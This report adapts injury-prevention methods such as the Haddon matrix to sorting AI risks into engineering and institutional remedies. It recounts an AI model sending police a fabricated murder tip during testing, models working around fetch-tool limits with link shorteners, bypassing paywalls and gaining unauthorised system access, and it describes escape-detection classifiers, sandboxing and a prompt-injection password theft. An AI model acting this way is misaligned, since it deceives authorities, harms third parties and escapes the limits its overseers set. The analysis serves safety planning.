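# Which AI risks yield to engineering fixes and which need institutional change: a sorting method from injury prevention

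## What injury prevention teaches, and the terms used here

Injury prevention is the branch of public health that studies physical harm from crashes, falls, burns, poisonings and violence, and how to reduce it. For about sixty years its researchers have tried to work out which dangers shrink when an engineer changes a product, and which shrink only when people change their habits or when companies and governments change their rules. A campaign aimed at the wrong target can cost a lot of money without saving anyone.

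People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question. A developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests or put a filter in front of it. A government can license developers or make them pay for the harm their systems do. Injury prevention has tools for sorting out which risks call for which remedy. Researchers developed those tools with cars, machines and medicine bottles in mind, and the application to AI alignment and misuse is this report's own.

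### From fault to energy

For centuries people thought injuries were acts of God or the results of carelessness and malice. *Reducing the Burden of Injury* (Institute of Medicine, 1999) says that, on this view, the main ways to prevent them are "prayer and human improvement". In a memo on the history of car-crash control, Kelley (2004) writes that the early decades of road safety work went almost entirely into changing behaviour. Because every crash involved a driver, policymakers and carmakers presumed that drivers caused the deaths and injuries. A driver may well cause a crash, but the injuries also depend on the car's steering column, door locks and dashboard.

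In 1942 Hugh De Haven, an inventor who became a crash researcher, published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. William Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) traces much of modern injury prevention to De Haven's work. In Haddon's account, De Haven saw that the outcome of an impact depends on how much force a body can stand and on the conditions in which it stops, not on speed alone. Haddon, a physician who had moved from government to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, developed most of the field's tools.

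If someone falls from a height h and comes to rest over a distance d, the average deceleration is about h/d times gravity. A person who falls 50 feet lands at nearly 40 miles an hour. If the ground gives by one inch, the deceleration is about 600 times gravity; if it gives by six inches, it is about 100 times gravity, and the force is a sixth as large. How the force spreads over the body and how long it lasts also matter. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, recount that John Stapp, an American military physician, later tested the limits on himself. Strapped into a proper restraint, he went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, or roughly 20 times gravity on average, without permanent injury.

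Baker and Haddon call the practical lesson "packaging". A passenger thrown from a car will probably be injured, just as a vase thrown from its box in the post will probably break. Haddon believed that a substantial majority of the people who died in car crashes would have lived if their vehicles had packaged them properly. He gives no figure, and he was a campaigner as well as a scientist, but his claim is consistent with the physics.

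De Haven had shown what decides survival in a fall or a crash, but not what all injuries have in common. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon noticed that injuries, like infections, have seasons, outbreaks and different rates in town and country. But he took the equivalent of the germ to be things like a loose floorboard or a glass door. Haddon thought this was plainly a mistake, because in epidemiology the *agent* of a disease is the thing without which that disease cannot occur, and people also fall where there are no loose floorboards. In 1961 James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, correctly identified the agent as energy, which he divided into mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. Injury happens when too much of it reaches the body. Haddon says that he reached essentially the same view independently three months later. He added the cases where something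 interferes with the body's own use of energy, such as water in a drowning or carbon monoxide. On this account a moving car carries the agent of injury as a mosquito carries the agent of malaria, and one can often do more about the carrier than about the agent.

This meant researchers no longer needed to know why a harm began in order to stop it. Pasteurisation makes milk safe even when nobody knows which germs were in it. Baker and Haddon point out that a good guardrail saves drivers who are drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, as well as those whose brakes have failed. They therefore warn against choosing remedies by how important the causes are. Psychological factors may start many crashes, but that does not mean screening drivers for them is worth the money. This warning is useful for AI because developers often cannot tell why a system behaved as it did.

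Intent also became less important. The Institute of Medicine counts assault and suicide as part of the field, partly because injury records describe the mechanism of an injury more reliably than anyone's purpose. Some researchers thought violence was too different and too political to include, and the Institute conceded that motive matters more in violence than in unintended injury. That reservation also applies to using these tools on AI misuse, because attackers, unlike hazards such as ice on a road, look for gaps in the safeguards.

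A larger gap in the comparison is that fraud, a deleted database and a home-made toxin share no physical quantity, so AI has no counterpart to Gibson's short and complete list. An analyst can still look for something the harm requires and ask whether anyone can remove, weaken or block it.

### Active and passive measures

In the early 1960s Haddon began to sort public health measures by how much individuals have to do. He called a measure *active* if it requires much action from them and *passive* if it requires none, and he meant the words as two ends of a scale. (Some later histories credit the terms to his colleagues Leon Robertson and Susan Baker; Haddon says they developed his idea further.) When a dairy pasteurises milk or a city purifies its water, everyone who drinks it is safer without having to do anything. A family that boils its own water is safe only on the days when somebody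 remembers. Insulation on a lamp cord protects even a child who ignores a warning to handle the cord with care.

A passive measure protects people without their having to do anything, while an active measure works only if people do something each time.

Haddon claimed that public health agencies had consistently found passive measures "much more efficacious", and that these measures deserved a higher priority. He was summarizing experience, not reporting the result of a trial. He gave priority only to *proven* passive measures, so a measure does not qualify just by being automatic.

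Better evidence comes from comparing the field's three routes to prevention. *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report *Injury in America*, describes them: persuading people at risk to behave differently, requiring them to do so by law or rule, and protecting them automatically through the design of products and surroundings. The chapter ranks automatic protection as the most effective and persuasion as the least.

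Persuasion can fail even when it is done well. Baker and Haddon describe a television campaign for seat belts in an American community with two cable networks, where researchers showed the messages on only one. The messages were professional and viewers saw them many times, but belt use did not rise. Legal requirements work better, at least where the police can see who is complying. The National Academies report that about half of motorcyclists wore helmets without a law and almost all did with one. The case for automatic protection is clearest with poisons. If a manufacturer puts less than a toxic dose in each container, a child who finds it will probably live, whatever the parents have done. Childproof caps have prevented many deaths, although people sometimes leave them off, and telling parents to lock the cabinet is the least effective of the three measures.

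Two things seem to explain the ranking. First, people are less likely to take a precaution the more often they must repeat it and the more work it is. Second, those who neglect it tend to be the ones in most danger. Teenagers and drunk drivers wear seat belts less than other people do, even where the law requires it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a belt halves the risk of death and 80 per cent of drivers wear one. If the other 20 per cent would have accounted for 40 per cent of deaths had nobody worn a belt, belts halve only the remaining 60 per cent, so deaths fall by 30 per cent. They would fall by 40 per cent if all drivers faced the same risk, and by 50 per cent if a passive device gave every driver the same protection as a belt. The problem is worst with deliberate misuse, because the people a warning most needs to reach have already decided to ignore it.

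Persuasion can still help. The same chapter cites a school programme that reduced injuries to child pedestrians, and it says persuasion may be the only option where no device exists and a law would not work.

Workplace safety arrived at much the same ordering. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the American public health agency, lists five kinds of action from most to least effective:

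1. elimination, which removes the hazard;
2. substitution, which replaces it with something safer;
3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation;
4. administrative controls, such as training and job rotation;
5. personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators.

The top three work better because they need little from the worker, while the bottom two take continuing effort from workers and supervisors. According to the guidance, a good engineering control is part of the original design, is hard for users to tamper with and does not interfere with the job.

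AI researchers have begun to borrow this kind of ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shorter version in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. The guide puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because built-in properties tend to last, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. The paper arranges the protections for AI in a similar order, from the data a system learns from, to the system itself, to the world around it.

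They are not confident that the order holds, with good reason. The evidence they review suggests that filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which looks like inherently safe design, can leave a system ignorant of a complex scientific subject but does much less about simple tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to make a finished system "unlearn" a dangerous skill, but determined users can often bring the skill back. Unlike the insulation on a lamp cord, which stays on unless somebody strips it, a deep fix to an AI system has to be tested to see whether it lasts.

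### The AI terms

A *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's models learn to do this from large amounts of data rather than following rules written by hand. An *AI agent* is a model with tools that let it carry out a series of actions, such as browsing websites, running commands or sending messages, with little supervision. A *safeguard classifier* is a separate model that checks requests or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

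*Alignment risk* is the risk that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse risk* is the risk that a person uses an AI system to harm others. An agent deleting a company's records because that was the quickest way to finish its task is an example of alignment risk, while a criminal having the agent delete them is an example of misuse risk. Some cases involve both. For example, a thief might plant instructions on a web page that get a stranger's agent to hand over the stranger's passwords. The thief intends the harm, and the agent does what neither its developer nor its user wanted.

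*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse risk, as used here, is roughly the report's malicious use category. Alignment risk covers some of its malfunctions, including the loss of human control over AI, but not every mistake an AI makes. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, fall outside both terms.

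An *engineering fix* is a change to the AI system or its technical surroundings that lowers harm without depending on somebody to take care at each use. Engineers may still have to maintain it, as a city maintains its waterworks. An *institutional change* is a change in rules, liability, incentives or how organisations are run.

Institutional change differs from the "administrative controls" near the bottom of the workplace list, which are instructions that workers must follow every day. A law that makes a manufacturer fit a machine guard is an institutional change, but it produces an engineering control, which is near the top of the list.

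### How much people must do, and who must install it

An airbag requires no effort from the passenger, but it did require carmakers to change their behaviour, which in the United States took legal requirements and a long fight. Haddon's scale rates a safety measure by how much effort it requires from the person it protects. Whether a company will install the measure varies independently of that effort.

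| Measure | What the protected person does | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Nothing | Carmaker |
| Seat belt | Buckles it on every trip | Carmaker |
| Purified tap water | Nothing | Water supplier |
| Boiling water at home | Boils it every time | Nobody else |
| Safeguard classifier | Nothing | AI developer |
| Notice to check an AI's answers | Checks every answer | AI developer |

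The last two rows show why the confusion matters. A notice costs the developer almost nothing and leaves the work to the user. A classifier costs money to build and run, and it sometimes annoys customers by blocking harmless requests. A developer that cares only about its costs will prefer the notice, even though the classifier is more passive. Haddon saw carmakers reason this way. The companies that opposed a passive-protection requirement said safety was the individual's responsibility, which kept attention off their own executives.

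The airbag is a technical fix, and it took a law to bring it into use. Some people wrongly infer that no regulation is necessary because a technical fix exists, or that a problem was never technical because its fix needed a law.

A good fix also doesn't spread simply because experts know about it. *On Cogency, Professional Bias and Public Policy* (1987), an article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, describes a "seeming reluctance" of social and political institutions to act even when they have the technical knowledge to prevent injuries. In 1966, Congress gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for cars. In early 2026, there was much less legal authority of this kind over AI. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun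 to make them legal duties.

### Four questions and three verdicts

The sorting procedure puts four questions to each risk.

1. Is there an event to interrupt or a hazard to alter?
2. Does the best measure work without repeated human effort?
3. Will users or developers use up the gain?
4. Will those who must install it do so?

An engineering fix needs something to act on, such as an event or a hazard, so the procedure begins by looking for one. An agent's command to delete a database is an event that software can stop. A model's knowledge of how to make a toxin is a hazard that a developer can try to remove. An engineering fix has much less to act on when harm builds up over months of ordinary conversations, none of them alarming alone. The search uses two of Haddon's tools: a matrix that divides a harm into phases and factors, and a list of ten strategies for reducing damage from any hazard.

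The second question applies the active-passive scale to the best of those candidates. The third concerns *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because one is better protected. James Hedlund, in a memorial lecture for Haddon, describes the theory as the claim that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. Injury researchers have argued for decades about how often this happens. With AI, users may check a safer system less carefully, and developers may release a more dangerous one sooner. The fourth question is the one the airbag raised.

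The answers lead to one of three verdicts. *Engineering is enough* when a passive measure can interrupt the event or alter the hazard, most of its gain will last, and the firms that must install it have their own reasons to do so. *Engineering works if it is required* when the first two conditions hold but the firms have no reason of their own to install the measure. In the remaining cases *behaviour or institutions must change*, because there is nothing for a device to act on, the best measure depends on people's daily effort, or people would offset most of the measure's gain by taking more risks.

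Risks will not always fit neatly into one category. A measure may be passive for most users but fail against a determined few, or some developers may install it while others refuse. Haddon said his own tools help people think about their options but do not provide a formula for particular cases, and the same is true of these questions.

The second verdict also depends on an institution, since somebody has to make and enforce the rule, but it requires much less than the third. A rule about fitting airbags has to bind a few carmakers when they design a car, while a rule about buckling seat belts has to reach every driver on every trip.

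## Laying out a harm: the Haddon matrix and the ten strategies

An analyst has to break a harm into its parts before judging whether the risk offers an event to interrupt or a hazard to alter. People who skip this step tend to choose the remedy they already know. A machine-learning researcher thinks of more training and a lawyer thinks of liability, and both may overlook an ordinary tool like a spam filter.

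A harm can be broken down into four parts: what is damaged, the event in which the damage happens, whatever carries the harm to its target, and the technical and organisational surroundings. When a factory press crushes a hand, the four parts are the hand, the moment when a moving part catches it, the press, and the workshop with its lighting, supervisors and rules.

### Haddon's matrix for a machine

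Damage from any hazard comes at the end of a process, and Haddon divided that process into three phases: pre-event, event and post-event. He then crossed the phases with three factors. These were the human, the "vehicle" that carries the harm (a machine or a bottle of poison as much as a car), and the environment. In 1980 he showed how the resulting table works for injuries from an industrial machine. Slightly reworded, his entries are:

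| Phase | Worker | Machine | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise the work better |
| During | Do not hire workers whose bodies injure easily | Shut off the machine automatically if it catches someone | Provide alarms that other people can set off |
| After | Teach workers what to do when hurt | Fit a release that frees a trapped hand | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

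Below these nine cells, Haddon added a row for the results, which lists the injured people, damaged equipment and disrupted surroundings, with the costs of each and a grand total. He also suggested drawing arrows between cells that affect each other, such as the worker's body and the machine at the moment of contact.

A measure's row depends on when it takes effect. Employers hire people long before any accident, but Haddon put hiring in the middle row because a sturdier body changes what happens during the contact and does nothing to prevent it. The automatic shutoff is in that row for the same reason, although an engineer installs it in advance.

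Haddon wanted planners to go through the table cell by cell and ask what people had spent on each one and how well it had worked, what researchers knew and still needed to find out, and which measures deserved priority given their costs and effects. A blank cell may mean that nothing can be done there, or only that nobody has tried.

The table also separates a device from the arrangements that make people use it. *A life course approach to injury prevention* (Hosking, Ameratunga and colleagues, 2011) includes a matrix for car crashes where the seat belt appears three times in the middle row. Wearing a belt is in the column for people, having one in the car is in the column for vehicles, and the law requiring people to wear one is in the column for the environment. A planner who saw only the vehicle column would think the work was finished once every car had belts.

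### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases. The story reports only that the model indicated it might have information. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes a made-up eyewitness account. The instruction described in that headline should have covered submitting a false tip.

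The tip reached the site's records, but the system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Nobody at Anthropic or in the police department knew about it until 28 September, when, by Novaknown's account, the company found it in its own test logs. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Two days later it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such behaviour into four categories:

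- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's tool for fetching webpages.

The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police replied that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Both can be right, since a tip that no detective read did little damage, but only a spam filter kept detectives from seeing it.

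In this case the harm threatened the accuracy of the police records, investigators' time and, if the tip had gone further, the hopes of a victim's family. The event was the submission of the form. The carrier was the model, which could use websites. The surroundings included a live internet connection, the tip form and its spam filter, Anthropic's rules for running tests, and the police department's routine for handling tips.

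The "agent" in Haddon's sense was the false statement, not the AI agent. The AI agent carried the statement to the police, so the AI belongs in the column that Haddon used for machines and mosquitoes.

Haddon often split the environment into a physical and a sociocultural part. The same split works for AI if the physical part covers the networks, filters and websites around a model, and the sociocultural part covers organisations and rules. This gives the matrix twelve cells. The entries below are measures that could have helped in the Philadelphia case, including a few that did help or that Anthropic has since taken.

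| Phase | People | AI system | Technical surroundings | Organisations and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Test designers spell out which sites and actions they allow | Training makes the model less inclined to invent testimony | Tests run on copies of websites, with no live internet access | The company requires a review before any test touches live sites |
| During | Someone watches the run and stops it | The model leaves the form unsent | A filter blocks the submission before it leaves | The test plan gives a named person authority to halt a run |
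| After | Police staff recognise the tip as false | The model lists every form it has sent | A spam filter holds the tip back, and software searches the logs | The company must tell the police within a fixed time, and suspends live access |

Devices could fill the six cells in the two middle columns, if training counts as a change to a device. The cells under "People" depend on someone's attention during each test or each tip. Only an organisation can fill the cells in the last column. Software can find a false tip in a log and could send an automatic notice, but somebody with authority has to decide whether outsiders are entitled to hear about it, and how soon.

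The two kinds of cell address different parts of the delay. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to tell the police, or 81 days in all. The first 72 days were a failure of detection, which a nightly search of the logs for submitted forms might have cut to a day. The search would not have shortened the last nine days, in which people had to establish what had happened and decide whom to tell, but a rule with a deadline would have.

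In the top row, the live internet connection made everything else possible. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut it for internal evaluations. The suspension came after the false tip, so it belongs in the bottom row for this harm, but it takes effect before the next one. While it lasts, it protects every website owner from these tests without any action on their part. Managers made this decision and can reverse it. According to a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), access is to stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

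According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks clearer wording might have avoided some of the failures. The tests could have stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Clearer wording belongs in the matrix's cell for people before the event, and it has the usual weakness of instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that vague tasks are common in ordinary use, so it combines several layers of defence, including training and classifiers. The instruction not to submit anything destructive seems to have relied on the model seeing a fake witness statement as destructive.

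Isolation is more like a machine guard, but it can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An analyst who writes "no live internet" in a cell should therefore also write who checks the connection and how often.

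### Ten ways to reduce damage

People filling in a matrix from memory will mostly list measures they have already heard of. To prompt them further, Haddon also made a list of ten general strategies. He considered it in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. He started on it in 1962, and it reached its mature form for injuries in the 1970 paper "On the Escape of Tigers". That version dealt only with energy. By 1980 he had extended the list to hazards of every sort, including oil spills, weapons and "regimes that may, or do, wage war", so the later version suits AI better.

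The strategies follow in Haddon's order, each with one or two of his examples and a counterpart for AI.

1. **Do not create the hazard.** Governments can prevent the production of plutonium. A developer can decide not to train a system that would have a particular dangerous ability.
2. **Create less of it.** Manufacturers can put less lead in paint. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it.
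3. **Prevent the release of a hazard that exists.** Dairies pasteurise milk, and operators impound nuclear waste. A developer can withhold a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that would let anyone run a copy.
4. **Change how fast or how widely it is released.** Brakes and shutoff valves do this. A provider can limit how many requests a customer makes, or how many actions an agent takes in an hour.
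5. **Separate the hazard from what needs protection, in time or space.** Towns build walkways over dangerous roads. A company can test its agents on an isolated network with no route to real websites.
6. **Put a barrier between them.** Surgeons wear gloves, and poisons come with childproof caps. A safeguard classifier can stop a harmful request before the model answers it, or a harmful action before it runs.
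7. **Change the hazard's basic qualities.** Makers of cribs can set the slats too close together to strangle a child. Developers can train a model to have different dispositions, such as stopping to ask when it meets a restriction.
8. **Make the target more resistant.** Doctors immunise people, and builders make houses that withstand earthquakes. Software companies can repair security flaws before an AI system or its user exploits them.
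9. **Start to counter damage that has already begun.** Rescuers pull trapped miners out. An incident-response team can halt an agent, trace what it did and warn those affected.
10. **Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate.** Communities rebuild after fires. A company can restore the records its agent deleted and compensate their owner.

The strategies overlap. Filtering the training data reduces the amount of dangerous knowledge in a model, which is the second strategy, but it also changes the model's qualities, which is the seventh. The analyst can put it under either, because the purpose of the list is to bring to mind measures that would otherwise be missed.

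The ten strategies lead to at least two measures for the Philadelphia case that are not in the twelve cells above, although both would fit under technical surroundings. Under the fourth strategy, a cap could limit how many forms a model may submit in one run. This would not have prevented the false tip, but it would keep a worse run from sending hundreds. Under the eighth, the police could request a confirmed telephone number on their website.

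Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, find the first strategy especially useful because it makes people ask whether a hazard has to exist at all. Their examples include all-terrain vehicles, some types of handgun and certain toys. The answer depends on how the hazard is defined. If it is Claude, the first strategy means not building Claude, which is an extreme response to one false tip. If it is a test that sends a model to random live websites, the first strategy means not running that test. The narrower definition makes the strategy easier to carry out, but it can hide a larger problem, because cancelling the test leaves the model just as likely to send a false tip when working for a paying customer. It is therefore worth going through the list once for the narrow hazard and once for the broad one.

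Runyan and Baker also note that most of the ten strategies are passive, because they work by changing surroundings. For the public, most of the AI counterparts are passive too.

### How the layout goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably choosing the wrong event. If an analyst of the Philadelphia case chose the model's decision to lie as the event, every remedy would concern the model's character, much as early road-safety campaigns concerned the character of drivers. If the analyst chose a detective acting on the tip, the case would be excluded, because no detective did. Choosing the submission of the tip lets the analyst consider the live connection, a filter on outgoing forms, the spam filter and the logs.

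In Haddon's car matrix, the event is the crash itself, when energy reaches bodies, and not the drinking or the skid that came before. For AI, the event is the moment when the harm reaches whatever needs protection. That moment can be hard to see when everything happens quickly. A car crash injures people in less than a tenth of a second, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety filmed crashes with high-speed cameras so that viewers could follow them. Haddon says first-time viewers commonly exclaimed that they had never understood what went on in a crash. An AI agent can fill in and send a form in seconds, but people can follow what it did by reading the transcript, a step-by-step log of its actions, and look for the last step at which a block would have worked.

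A device aimed at one event may be useless against another that looks similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment, probing it aggressively or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This device belongs in the middle row and closely resembles Haddon's automatic shutoff. Even if the classifier had been in place in July, it would probably have missed the false tip, because the model had not escaped from anything and its internet access was part of the test.

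Another mistake is to leave the bottom row empty. Baker and Haddon complained that the old idea of "accident prevention" did this by ignoring the many ways to make an injury less severe when nobody can prevent the accident. The equivalent in AI is to address safety only before a model's release. A company that does so may have no quick way to find out what its models have done.

Anthropic's search for the four break-ins shows how much work goes into that row. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or roughly 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed.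 The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins, but Anthropic published the result on 9 September, and the false tip from July came to light only on 28 September. The tip was a milder kind of case, in which a model filled in a form open to any visitor, and a search designed around break-ins may miss such cases.

The hazard can also change in response to safeguards, which is easy to overlook. Attackers adapt, and a model may get around a restriction without anyone wanting it to. In its October report, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it describes "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. When Anthropic's tool limited which pages Claude could fetch, Claude in some cases used link-shortening services to get past the limit.

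For a hazard of this kind, an analyst has to fill in the table more than once. After entering a measure, the analyst asks what the model or the attacker would do next and enters that as a new event. For example, if the fetch tool refuses an address, the next event is a request for a shortened link to the same address, and the remedy is to check where the link leads. This can go on for a long time, so it makes sense to stop when the remaining routes take too much time or too many resources to be worth using, and to start again when a more capable model comes out.

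The method fits worst where harm builds up over years and no event occurs. Haddon proposed to define injuries as damage that becomes apparent within 48 hours, partly to separate them from slower conditions such as lead poisoning. He knew the line was artificial, since one large force on the spine causes what people call an injury, while small forces over a long time cause disc disease. He saw no logical reason why the speed of the damage should decide its priority. Hosking and colleagues point out that users of the matrix typically fill the pre-event row with things that happen shortly before the event. For an old woman's fall, they might list a loose rug but would be less likely to list the neighbourhood where she grew up, although active children are more likely to become active adults and physical activity helps prevent falls in old age.

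A person's gradually increasing dependence on a chatbot also has no distinct event to enter in the middle row. If that row stays blank after an honest attempt to fill it, the analyst should not invent an event. A device would have nothing to interrupt, although there may still be a hazard to alter.

### Matrices for automated vehicles, and STPA

Around 2019, transport-safety researchers drew up versions of the matrix for automated vehicles, where the column for the driver no longer made much sense. For cars that do all the driving, at least in some conditions, they proposed six factors: the human, the vehicle's software, its hardware, the communications network, the roads and the social environment. An AI system that acts through other companies' software needs a similar division, because different firms control the model, the tools and the websites.

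They combined the matrix with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents in complex systems. Each layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. The usual matrix lists measures side by side, while this version helps users consider whether one measure would still work if another failed.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 10,000 test runs would send a false form without protection. Clearer instructions halve this to 10, and a filter on outgoing forms stops 80 per cent of those, leaving 2. Detecting these quickly prevents three-quarters of the damage from each, so the remaining damage is half that of one undetected form. Together, the three measures reduce total harm by 97.5 per cent, although none achieves more than 80 per cent alone. If the filter is a model with the same blind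 spot as the model it checks, it might stop only 40 per cent of the forms that get past the instructions. Six would then get through instead of two, and the remaining damage would triple.

The same researchers were concerned about assumptions designers make without knowing it. The first airbags suited upright passengers the size of an adult man. They killed some children and shorter women in front seats, and manufacturers kept installing them while this was happening. Writing the assumption behind each device beside it in the matrix would help. For a filter that checks forms, the entry might be "assumes that the filter can distinguish a test form from a real one."

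Engineers also use a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for complex systems such as aircraft. An analyst using STPA starts from the losses to avoid and then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and of the information that flows back. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller

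- fails to give it;
- gives it when it should not;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's staff controlled the model through its instructions and internet access, and the model controlled what went into the form. The staff should not have told the model to carry out tasks on random live sites, nobody told it to stop, and the warning to the police came too late. The diagram would also show a line from the logs back to the staff, and the analyst would have to ask what information it carries and when. For ten weeks the logs held a record of the false tip without the staff knowing. A matrix would show that gap only if someone thought to write "search the logs" in the bottom row.

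STPA is therefore better at finding failures of communication between parts that all work as designed. But it takes more time, and the analyst needs a reasonably complete picture of who controls what. A company can draw this for its own test system, but it is much harder to draw for a criminal using a downloaded model on a private computer, where the developer has no control left to analyse. The matrix is quick and takes less knowledge to use, so it makes sense to start there and turn to STPA when several automated systems and teams depend on each other.

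### Choosing among the options

A full matrix contains many measures but no basis for choosing among them. Haddon said his tools supply no formula and do not settle policy questions, such as whether to reduce injuries at work at all. A company that treated the cells as a to-do list and tried to fill all twelve might spend most of its money where it did the least good.

In 1998 the injury researcher Carol Runyan added a third dimension to the matrix to help with the choice, a set of criteria for judging the entry in each cell. Hosking and colleagues give effectiveness, cost, equity and feasibility as examples. Four measures for the Philadelphia case might be rated as follows, though these ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

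| Measure | Effectiveness | Cost | Equity | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut live internet access for tests | Very high for tests, none for customers' use | Tests become less realistic | The company bears the burden | High; Anthropic has done it |
| Filter outgoing forms | Good if the filter recognises sensitive forms | Development work, and some harmless forms blocked | The company bears most of it | Fairly high |
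| Write clearer test instructions | Modest | Low, but recurs with every test | The company bears the burden | High |
| Ask for a confirmed phone number on the tip site | Good against careless automated tips | Low for each site | Frightened witnesses lose their anonymity | Low, because every such site would have to act |

The last measure might stop most false tips from AI models, but it would move the burden from the company that caused the problem to the police and their witnesses, and some genuine tips would never arrive, so effectiveness can't be the only criterion. Cutting live access does best on most criteria for as long as the company can do without realistic tests. But it does nothing for customers who use the same model on the live web, for whom the filter looks more promising.

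The criteria would probably rule out one entry in Haddon's table, refusing to hire workers who injure easily. This is cheap and feasible, and it would reduce injuries, but it would also deny jobs to people who had done nothing wrong and leave the machine as dangerous as before.

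## Grading each measure by how much people must do

Two measures can sit in neighbouring cells of a matrix and still demand very different amounts of work. In the Philadelphia case, an engineer would install a filter on outgoing forms once, while someone would have to write clear instructions for each new test. The second step of the procedure places every measure on Haddon's scale from active to passive, using four questions:

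1. Who has to act?
2. How often?
3. How attentively?
4. What happens if they don't?

The fourth question is often the most informative. A seat belt works only if someone remembers to fasten it, whereas an airbag needs no action from the driver. The table below applies the questions to seven common AI protections, ordered roughly from most active to most passive.

| Protection | Who acts, and when | Attention needed | If they don't |
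|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that answers may be wrong | The user, at every answer | High | The error stands |
| Approval prompt | The user, at every risky action | High | A careless click lets the action run |
| Parental controls | A parent, at set-up and for each new account | Moderate | The child has no protection |
| Isolation | Whoever configures it, and again for each new tool | High at set-up, none during use | The agent can reach too much or too little |
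| Safe default setting | Nobody, unless someone wants to change it | None | The protection stays on |
| Safeguard classifier | The developer, who maintains it | None from the user | It keeps running but slowly goes out of date |
| Change to the model | The developer, in training | None from the user | The change lasts as long as the training holds |

An approval prompt makes an agent wait until a person allows its next action. If the person ignores the prompt, the agent stays idle and no harm follows. Clicking "approve" without reading is a problem because it leaves the same record as a careful decision.

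Parental controls are passive for the child but active for the parent, so the first question has to cover everyone involved. If a company turned on the same restrictions for every account it believed to be a child's, it would no longer matter if a parent forgot to do so.

Isolation is also mixed. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version for Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with an AI agent. The agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are needed because an agent with free network access could send out a user's passwords, and one with free access to files could escape the isolated environment. According to *claude code sandboxing*, a summary of the post, isolation cut approval prompts by 84 per cent in internal testing. But somebody has to adjust the limits whenever the agent needs a new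 tool. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containing its agents than into any other way of limiting the damage they can do, and many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in this area.

### Approval prompts against a classifier

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calls the approval prompt the de facto safety response across agent software. The best direct comparison between prompts and a passive substitute comes from Claude Code, which used to prompt users by default before most commands and file changes. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing that default with "auto mode". By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions.

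In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in the user's place, as Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but the classifier examines actions such as web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer alternative.

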